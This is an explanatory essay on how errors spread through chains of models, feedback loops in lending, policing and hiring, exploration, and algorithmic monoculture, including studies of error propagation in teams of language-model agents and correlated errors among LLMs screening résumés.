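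Adjusting the last step for the understated debts would solve this problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) study what they call self-defeating improvements, in which the system ends up worse even after engineers retrain the later models on the new inputs.

Their main example is software that a self-driving car might use. One model estimates depth from a pair of camera images, and other models use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the depth model with a better one, whose average error on a test of depth estimation was 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors. They tried two designs for each detector and scored them on a scale from 0 to 100.

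| Detector | Score with the old depth model | Score with the better depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, second design | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The new depth model had a lower average error, but it was more accurate only for nearby objects. It was less accurate for distant ones, which mattered more to the car detectors because most of the cars were relatively far away. Similarly, a new income model could be better on average because it reads salaried workers' payslips more accurately, yet be worse for a lender whose customers are mostly self-employed.

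The pedestrian detectors had a different problem. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new depth model was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose images had become noisier, and this probably made it harder to learn to recognize pedestrians. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model improved both detectors.

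Wu and colleagues quote the maxim "changing anything changes everything" from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google. That paper also warns about undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, a bank's marketing department might use the lending department's risk scores to choose whom to offer a credit card. If lending doesn't know this and rescales the scores without warning marketing, marketing may start sending offers to the wrong people.

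### SafeRent's tenant scores

Credit records are also used outside lending. Companies use them to help calculate scores that they sell to landlords, so a gap in someone's credit record can affect where they live.

In May 2022 two Black women sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent Solutions and a property manager that used its scores. Both women had housing vouchers, public subsidies that pay most of a tenant's rent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the scores ranged from 200 to 800 and relied heavily on credit history and eviction records.

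The plaintiffs alleged that the scores did not account for vouchers and disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants who held them. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), which represented the plaintiffs, said that credit history included debts unrelated to renting and did not accurately predict a successful tenancy.

If the allegations were right, the scores had two separate faults. The first was in the scoring itself, which ignored vouchers. Suppose the rent is $1,600 and a voucher pays $1,200 of it. The landlord depends on the tenant for only $400, so a score that ignores the voucher overstates the risk even if the credit record is accurate. The second fault was inherited from the credit records. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are less accurate for minority borrowers, and a tenant score built on the same records may well have the same weakness.

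A person at the end of the chain could have caught either fault. One of the plaintiffs, Mary Louis, appealed with references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. As Fortune (2024) reported, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

No court decided whether the scores were inaccurate or discriminatory. In July 2023 a federal judge rejected SafeRent's argument that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it and allowed the discrimination claims to continue. But at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The judge dismissed the claims against SafeRent under the state's consumer protection law. The parties then settled, and the court gave the settlement final approval in November 2024.

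SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including up to $1.175 million for rejected applicants. It also agreed that for at least five years it would not give landlords a score or a recommendation for voucher holders unless civil rights experts had validated the model. According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher. The certification should stop landlords from using the score on the people for whom it was allegedly most misleading, though it doesn't make the score more accurate.

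### Errors in teams of AI agents

Developers also build teams of agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps, use software tools and exchange messages. The agents don't have to run in a fixed order, and how far an error spreads depends partly on which agents receive each other's output.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, office work and programming. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their answers without checking them. In centralized teams, a coordinating agent checked the others' work. In decentralized teams, the agents debated with each other, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. Every arrangement was given the same total amount of computing.

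| Arrangement | Error amplification factor | Tasks solved | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |

Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often. The 17 in the first column is the teams' amplification factor, which estimates from the agents' logs how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not how many more mistakes they made. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the factor did not significantly predict how many tasks a team solved.

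*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares these factors with its own formula, but the two can't be measuring the same thing. Under the formula, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The teams in the main experiments had no more than four agents, so the formula would allow them to fail at most four times as often.

Teams that checked their work through a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easier to verify. Teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more errors than single agents. But checking used up much of the budget, and teams with a coordinator solved about as many tasks as single agents overall.

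The benefit depended on the task. Centralized teams scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate questions, but 50% lower on a planning game in which each step depended on the previous one. This suggests that a lender might gain more from using separate agents to verify an applicant's income, job and property than from using a separate agent for each step of a single calculation.

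In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false claim in teams of agents and tracked its spread. When the agents communicated through a central hub, all of them ended up repeating the claim or relying on it. On average, 98% of agents did so in decentralized teams and 92% in layered teams, where each layer passes its work to the next. The average was 82% when agents in the same layer could also talk to one another.

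Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model like those used for infections. In each round, every agent that holds the claim has a probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages. An agent that reads k such agents therefore adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − β)^k

In decentralized teams β was 0.37, so an agent with three such sources had a 75% chance of adopting the claim in the next round. Agents abandon the claim at a rate δ, which was 0.025 in these teams and no higher in the others. A claim tends to spread if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If four agents all read each other's messages, ρ is 3 and βρ is 1.11, about 44 times δ. A false claim would die out by itself only if agents became far better at rejecting such claims.

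The two studies seem to disagree about central coordination. In Kim and colleagues' study, coordinators limited errors, while in Xie and colleagues' study, the hub spread an error to every agent. A likely explanation is that a central agent reaches the whole team, so it can stop an error if it checks what it receives and will otherwise spread it. The errors also differed, since one study measured mistakes that agents made during their work and the other planted a claim.

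A single agent can also carry its own mistakes into later steps. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five models long data-analysis tasks with an average of 33 requests, many of which depended on earlier results. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Some of the fall may be because later requests were more complicated. But problems with keeping track of earlier work accounted for 52% to 69% of each model's failures, and cascading errors were the most common type. The models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

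The researchers also tried clearing the agent's stored variables and results partway through a task, forcing it to rebuild them. This helped slightly when the agent had been doing badly, probably because it removed wrong results. When the agent had been doing well, it did considerable harm because it removed correct results. Clearing stored work is therefore a poor general remedy, and it helps to know first whether something has gone wrong.

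A check is most likely to find an error if it uses evidence that the earlier step didn't produce. A second model that reads only the first one's summary can detect contradictions but not missing facts, and if it shares the first model's bias, it will probably miss the same mistakes. If software records an applicant's $5,000 income as $4,750, recalculating the debt ratio from that figure would give the same wrong answer. Comparing the figure with deposits in the applicant's bank account could reveal the missing $250.

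## Decisions that become the next training data

In a feedback loop, the results of a model's decisions go into the data that its next version learns from, so an error can produce data that seems to support it. Repairing the original fault may not be enough, because the lender or employer still lacks the records that the fault kept it from collecting. In a chain of models without such a loop, an error only passes forward to later models. If a parser misreads the dates of a job, a candidate loses an interview, but once the employer repairs the parser, it reads the next candidate's dates correctly.

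### A lending loop step by step

A hypothetical lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, so it breaks even on a group if one in 11 borrowers (about 9.1%) defaults. It estimates each occupation's default rate from its own past loans. The true rate is 8% for taxi drivers and 12% for chefs, but the lender has made only 50 loans to each group, and chance has distorted both estimates.

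| | Taxi drivers | Chefs |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 8% | 12% |
| Defaults in the first 50 loans | 7 (14%) | 3 (6%) |
| Lender's decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Loans in the next year | 0 | 500, of which 60 default |
| Estimate after retraining | 7 of 50 (14%) | 63 of 550 (11.5%) |
| Lender's next decision | Refuse | Refuse |

The lender underestimates how reliable taxi drivers are, so it refuses them and never sees another one repay. The same 50 loans remain its only evidence about them, so the estimate stays at 14% however often the lender retrains its model. The mistake about chefs was just as large and cost the lender $80,000, but a year of lending corrected it.

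The loop therefore corrects mistakes in applicants' favor but preserves mistakes against them. Such a loop can start by chance, without prejudice. If a group's true default rate is 8%, there is a 37% chance that at least five of its first 50 borrowers will default, which is enough for this lender to stop lending to the group. With 1,000 loans to learn from, the chance that it would stop is about 11%, so small groups are at more risk.

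Refusals can also affect applicants' own records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop through the features, in which a borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. A taxi driver whom every lender refuses can't raise their score that way because they have no loan to repay.

### When a loop runs away

The estimate for taxi drivers is stuck, but it doesn't get worse. Some other loops make an initial difference grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains how this can happen with software that uses crime records to decide where to send police.

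In one thought experiment, the police have one officer for two neighborhoods and an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded crime in neighborhood A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, they draw a ball, put it back, and send the officer to the matching neighborhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of that color.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues want to patrol each area in proportion to its crime, so B should get 67% of the patrols. The table shows the average course of the process, ignoring chance, starting with ten balls of each color. The last column includes a correction explained below.

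| Day | Red balls | Black balls | Patrols sent to B | Patrols sent to B with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 58% |
| 600 | 30 | 90 | 75% | 61% |
| 1,600 | 50 | 250 | 83% | 64% |
| 5,850 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% | 66% |

Without the correction, the share is right on day 250 but keeps rising. By then the officer goes to B twice as often as to A and is twice as likely to find a crime on each visit, so black balls accumulate four times as fast as red ones, and B eventually gets all the patrols.

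The process runs away because the police learn about crime only where they send the officer, and they don't adjust their crime counts for how often they looked. Ensign and colleagues prove that under these conditions any difference in crime rates, even 10% against 11%, eventually sends every patrol to the neighborhood with more crime. This can take a very long time. With those two rates and ten balls of each color at the start, neighborhood B would take about 790 years to reach even two thirds of the patrols on average, and in the meantime early luck would matter more than the difference in crime rates. If the rates are equal, luck and the starting balls determine the final split, and the police never discover that the rates are equal.

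Crimes that residents report don't depend on patrols, so including them weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. If reports reflect the true rates and have the same weight as the officer's discoveries, B's share in the example settles at 73%.

The correction is to leave some of the discovered crimes out of the training data. If police spend 90% of their time in A, the correction omits 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after finding a crime and adding a new ball only if the second ball's color differs from the first's. Patrolling an area more then no longer produces more records.

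Ensign and colleagues tested this on data from Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. An urn model that used only discovered crimes sent every patrol to that area, while the corrected model came close to the right share. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial program. Its predictions varied widely from run to run, and with the correction they fluctuated around the right level. These results assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the correction may fail if they don't.

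Lending is somewhat different because a lender normally divides defaults by loans, so lending more to a group doesn't in itself make the group look riskier. But reweighting only works if every neighborhood has some chance of a visit, and the same limit applies to loans. A lender that refuses all taxi drivers has no new records of them to reweight.

### Retraining that looks like progress

The lender could instead use reject inference to guess how the taxi drivers would have repaid. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) evaluated several such methods in a repeated cycle of lending and retraining, using three real datasets, and found that accuracy could improve while recall collapsed.

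Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. Recall is the share of positive cases that the model finds. Scarone and Baeza-Yates write that the ability to screen out defaulters deteriorates, so "positive" here means "will default". In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 applicants would default.

| | First model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 60 | 15 |
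| Approved, and default | 40 | 85 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 90 | 5 |
| Approved, and repay | 810 | 895 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 91% |
| Recall | 60% | 15% |
| Lender's profit | $205,000 | $22,500 |

The second model makes fewer mistakes, but more of them are expensive. Retraining can have this effect because the new model learns from the 850 people the first model approved. Only 4.7% of them defaulted, compared with 10% of all applicants. Reject inference, which assigns labels to refused applicants, can't fix this if those labels come from a model with the same fault.

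Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, had reported nearly the opposite. When they retrained models on approved applicants without reject inference, accuracy mostly fell and recall rose. They define "positive" as "will repay", which could explain the difference in recall, since a more lenient model approves more of the people who would repay. In the example above, the share of those people who are approved rises from 90% to 99%.

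However, some of the paper's figures don't fit its definition of "positive". On data about credit card customers in Taiwan, one model had an accuracy of 81% and a recall of 35%. About 78% of those customers did not default, so if they were the positives, a model that missed 65% of them would be wrong about half of all customers. The figures make sense only if "positive" means "will default" for this data, so it is unclear what the rise in recall means.

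Reject inference can also help. In simulated lending cycles where the missing labels depended only on recorded features, Kozodoi and colleagues' selective method recovered over a fifth of the performance lost by training only on accepted applicants, though most of the loss remained.

In their 2026 paper, Scarone and Baeza-Yates also tried approving some of the applicants the model would refuse. Approving 2–5% of them was enough to reveal how serious the loop was, at almost no cost. Approving none gave the highest accuracy, so a lender that judged the experiment by accuracy would cancel it, even though approving some improved the lender's ability to screen out defaulters.

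### When decisions change the applicants

A lender's decisions can change the applicants as well as the lender's records. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or leave someone with a debt they can't manage. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" when a model changes the population it makes predictions about. If the population doesn't respond too strongly, and some mathematical conditions hold, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that best fits the data its own decisions produce.

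That result assumes that the lender learns every applicant's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a model as far from the right one as the model's settings allow.

Their proof uses a small example, restated here in terms of lending. All 1,000 applicants would repay, and 100 of them have a landline phone. The model can either ignore landlines or give a higher score to applicants who have one. If it starts with even a slight preference for landlines, the lender accepts only those 100 people. They all repay, and retraining raises the weight on landlines to the maximum. The other 900 applicants now have much lower scores, although the lender has learned nothing about them. The formula in the example is unusually rigid because it can't represent everyone repaying, so the example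 shows a worst case rather than the usual effect of retraining.

As a remedy, the researchers assume a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and train the model for the worst case within it. If the range contains the true value, the model stays within a calculable distance of the one that complete data would give, and a narrower range brings it closer. In lending experiments, it performed almost as well as a model trained on every applicant's outcome.

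*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that missing outcomes can also hide unfairness. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the lender approves 90 of them in one group and 30 in the other. The approval rates for good borrowers differ by 60 percentage points. But the lender can identify good borrowers only among the people it approved, so it calculates an approval rate of 100% for good borrowers in both groups and finds no gap.

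Predicting the missing outcomes can create a gap between groups as well as hide one. If a lender refuses a share r of a group, and its predictions for those people are off by ε on average, its estimate of the group's repayment rate is off by r × ε. Suppose the predictions are ten points too low for refused applicants in both groups, and the lender refuses 20% of one group and 60% of the other. It will underestimate the first group's repayment rate by two points and the second's by six, so two groups that repay at the same rate will appear to be four points apart.

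Approving more people from a disadvantaged group can benefit the lender later. At the break-even point in the earlier example, ten borrowers repay for every one who defaults, so a few more loans at that point cost the lender nothing on average. Suppose repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points and defaulting lowers it by 80. The 11 borrowers gain 20 points in total, and the lender will have slightly better applicants next time. If a default lowers the score by 150 points instead, they lose 50 in total.

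*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) identifies when a fairer policy ends up better for both the decision-maker and the people affected than one that looked equally defensible on the old data. With data on FICO scores, policies that gave fairness only a little weight were worse for at least one side and better for neither, provided the lender counted only the costs of loans it made. If it counted every wrong prediction as a cost, its results could improve because its decisions had worsened borrowers' prospects.

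### Training on text written by models

A similar loop can occur when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that quality declined and rare content disappeared first. They called this model collapse. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of texts and each model writes 100 texts to train the next. The chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase is 37%, and if that happens, no later model can learn it.

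Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that the collapse came from throwing away the original data. When they kept the real text and added each generation's output to it, the errors stayed within a limit. The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of handling the data. Developers now often train on model-written text that they have filtered or checked. The dispute in 2026 is therefore mostly about how much human text they need to keep and how reliably they can identify it.

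This matters for hiring because applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés. But keeping old data won't solve the lender's problem with taxi drivers, because the lender never collected the data it needs. To get that data, it has to make some decisions that its model advises against, which researchers call exploration.

### Interviewing candidates the model is unsure about

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) provides the best evidence on exploration in hiring. It uses records from a Fortune 500 company that was choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It compares the company's recruiters with two algorithms that each predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed.

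The first algorithm learned from past outcomes and chose the applicants with the highest predictions. The second chose those whose likely range had the highest upper end. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20%, with a likely range of 18% to 22%, and another has a predicted chance of 15%, with a range of 5% to 25%. The first algorithm chooses the first applicant. The second algorithm chooses the other, because 25% is higher than 22%. If applicants similar to the second one then do badly in interviews, their range narrows and they lose this advantage.

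| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm trained on past outcomes | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose people who were more likely to be hired, and both selected more women than the recruiters did. But the first cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. The exploring algorithm had no target for diversity, but it favored applicants unlike those in the data, where Black and Hispanic applicants were underrepresented. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and gender, the algorithms still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

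The hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimates would be misleading if screeners had noticed good qualities that the data didn't record. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing the applicants chosen by strict and lenient screeners. Those chosen by strict screeners did no better, which suggests that screeners had little ability to spot such qualities.

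A larger limitation is that the company decides who is hired, so an algorithm that predicts hiring can repeat the interviewers' mistakes. For a small number of employees, the researchers also had performance ratings and promotions. Both algorithms' scores seemed to track these better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, but the company had already hired all of these people. The exploring algorithm was also limited in how much it could learn, because the simulation could add outcomes only for people the company had actually interviewed.

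### Who pays for exploration

The algorithm that explored produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the one trained on past outcomes, but 17 more than the recruiters did. Exploration also takes interviews away from applicants who would otherwise have had them, and unsuccessful candidates lose some time.

A lender risks more with such an experiment. The lender in the first example estimates that 14% of taxi drivers default, so it would expect to lose $270 on each one, or $81,000 on 300 loans. At the true rate of 8%, 24 of the 300 would default and the lender would earn $18,000. Its estimated default rate would then fall to 8.9% (31 defaults in 350 loans), and it would start to approve taxi drivers. But it can't know the true rate in advance. If that rate were 12%, like the chefs', the same experiment would lose $48,000.

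The cost of choosing at random also depends on how much of the business it covers. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulates debt collection, and choosing at random in 8% of decisions lowered the collector's score by 0.5–0.6%, or about $1.50 per decision. The simulation did not test the effect on cash collected from full settlements.

Borrowers who default in such an experiment can be left with a debt and a damaged credit record, while the lender and later applicants benefit from what the lender learns. Besides keeping the loans small, the lender could leave these defaults out of credit reports, but that would make other lenders' records less accurate. Some decisions are too serious to randomize, and Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of deciding bail with a coin toss.

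Refusing to explore also harms people, because the lender turns away applicants who would have repaid. In the example, 92 of every 100 taxi drivers it rejects would have repaid, but its accounts show no loss from rejecting them.

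## The same error repeated across employers and lenders

If a lender wrongly refuses a taxi driver a loan, the driver can usually apply to another lender. But if both lenders use the same model, or models trained on similar data, the second may well repeat the mistake.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model that always gives her the same answer, the chance is one in five. She would get two wrong rejections on average in both cases, so someone who audited each employer separately would find the same error rate.

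| Different models in use among the ten employers | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% |

The table is based on the assumption that different models err independently. In practice they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, which researchers call correlated errors. As a result, every firm a person applies to may reject them, which is called systemic exclusion. Systemic exclusion isn't always a mistake, since every hospital should reject a surgeon who has no license.

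"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of similar plants. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Picking on the Same Person* that sharing components such as datasets may be enough for firms to produce the same outcomes, even if their systems aren't identical.

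### Rejections by one vendor's models

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. Employers rarely considered applicants the model did not recommend. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

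Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently turned down half its applicants, which is more than the actual average of 42%, the figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%.

Few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. But 12 of the games were the same for every position, and an applicant's results stayed valid for 330 days. Different models therefore used the same results, and one poor performance could affect someone's applications throughout that period.

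The researchers also examined Kline and colleagues' experiment, which sent fictitious applications to large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to employers that share a vendor. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, and unconnected employers would still often turn down the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so nobody knows how many of the rejections were errors.

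Applying more widely reduces the risk of being rejected everywhere. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But people usually apply to similar jobs. If they chose among positions that had attracted some of the same applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

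A vendor's overall figures can also hide gaps at individual employers. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which easily meets the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of the applications from Black applicants.

The pattern also appears outside hiring. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of commercial systems that process images, text and speech, which failed on the same cases more often than chance would predict. When one system improved, this mostly helped people whom its competitors already classified correctly. Some cases are harder for everyone, but that is unlikely to fully explain the results of a test on images of skin lesions. Three models' results were unusually alike for darker skin, while dermatologists' results showed no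 such difference.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two accurate language models will often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of tests, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%.

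Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree on wrong answers more often than by chance. But models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more than others. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An employer that buys the most accurate model available may therefore make the same mistakes as its competitors.

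Models also tended to make similar errors when they rated résumés. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the pairs themselves and treated their own ratings as correct. By that standard, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms each picked one of these models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 0.3% if every firm had ranked applicants at random, and 75% if all had used the same model. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates.

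Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked when in a model's development this similarity appears. They tested ten models from different companies before post-training (the "base" version) and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Each model chose between two job applicants in 760 comparisons across 76 occupations. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest each combination of Black or White, male or female, and younger or older. They counted that applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other applicant more than half the time.

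| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants systemically excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest and highest rates among the eight groups | 2.9% and 8.3% | 12.2% and 21.7% |

One of the two applicants in each comparison has to lose, so these rates need a baseline. About 1% of applicants would have been excluded if each model had chosen independently and been equally likely to prefer either applicant, and about half if all ten had always agreed.

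Agreement on merit accounts for part of the rise in the exclusion rate. After post-training, the match between an applicant's job title, degree and skills and those in the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%. The correlation between two models' choices, averaged over the eight versions of an applicant, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Bone and colleagues conclude that the increased correlation between choices is the main reason for the higher exclusion rate. However, an applicant whose profile matches the vacancy won't necessarily do the job better, so some of this agreement could be shared error.

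Post-training also introduced or worsened a bias against older applicants, whose graduation years implied ages of 45 to 58. It lowered their chance of selection by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a ten-point gap, while a few other models were already biased before post-training. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

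After post-training, exclusion was more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. The gap between the exclusion rates of the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between those rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

Intermediate versions of one model, Olmo 3, suggest that the age bias arose when its developers trained it on example answers. That stage also did the most to improve its judgment of qualifications, so skipping it would be a poor remedy. The study used brief profiles rather than full résumés, and all ten models were small enough to run on a single processor, so the large commercial models that employers rent may behave differently.

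### How a more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of hires

Sharing an algorithm can also harm employers, even if the algorithm is better than what they used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for a simple market with the following premises:

1. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and each candidate would be worth the same to either firm.
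2. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters.
3. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.
4. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available, and candidates accept the offer they get.

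The theorem also requires two conditions on the errors. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. And a firm that hires second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The theorem then states that, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would prefer to use whatever the other does, even though their hires would be better in total if both used recruiters.

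Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A recruiter recognizes the outstanding candidate half the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. The algorithm recognizes her 70% of the time and otherwise also ranks them at random. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Competitor uses a recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 45.8% | 40.8% |
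| Firm uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

The firm does better with the algorithm in both columns, and so does its competitor. But when both use it, each has a 45.0% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, compared with 45.8% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 91.7% to 90% because the second firm to hire has no new information. If the algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas a second recruiter might notice someone the first had overlooked.

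In this example, the loss disappears if the algorithm recognizes her at least 75% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case where the loss is about 4%, and another, with three firms, where it is under 0.2%. With some kinds of random error, sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps. Their result shows that better algorithms can lead to worse hiring, but not that they usually do.

A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026), proves a limit on how bad the outcome can be. When each firm chooses its own source of advice, the people hired are worth in total at least half as much as under the best combination of the available sources. This holds for any number of firms, but it requires, roughly, that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A source with a strong enough prejudice doesn't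 meet this condition, and the guarantee weakens as the prejudice grows.

The case for independent judgment is stronger when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. If firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, but with many firms the cutoff is so high that few weak applicants reach it by luck. As the number of firms grows, they end up hiring almost exactly the best applicants, as long as very large errors are rare enough. If all the firms share one algorithm, adding more firms doesn't correct its mistakes, and some strong applicants lose out to weaker ones whom it overrates.

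Applicants can gain from a shared algorithm. In this model it doesn't change how many people find jobs, but everyone who finds one gets their first choice of employer, because an applicant who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them. When firms judge applicants independently, many people end up at a firm they like less. For some strong applicants, the shared algorithm raises both the chance of getting their favorite job and the risk of getting none. The shared algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who can send more applications.

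Kim and colleagues found much the same when they simulated markets with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When all the firms used one model, applicants who found work got jobs with employers they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

When all the employers shared one randomly chosen model, they hired fewer of the applicants whom the researchers had rated highest. They did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models had more similar errors than a random selection did, but accuracy mattered more than variety in that test.

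### What a second opinion is worth

An employer or lender might try to catch a model's errors by asking other models and averaging their scores. Arbuzov gives a formula for how much this helps. If k evaluators have biases with a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces bias as well as this number of independent evaluators would:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.9, this is 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.9), or about 1.1.

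| Evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 | 1.11 |

Averaging the twelve scores still cancels much of their random error, reducing it to 29% of a single score's. The panel's answers become much more consistent but stay almost as biased.

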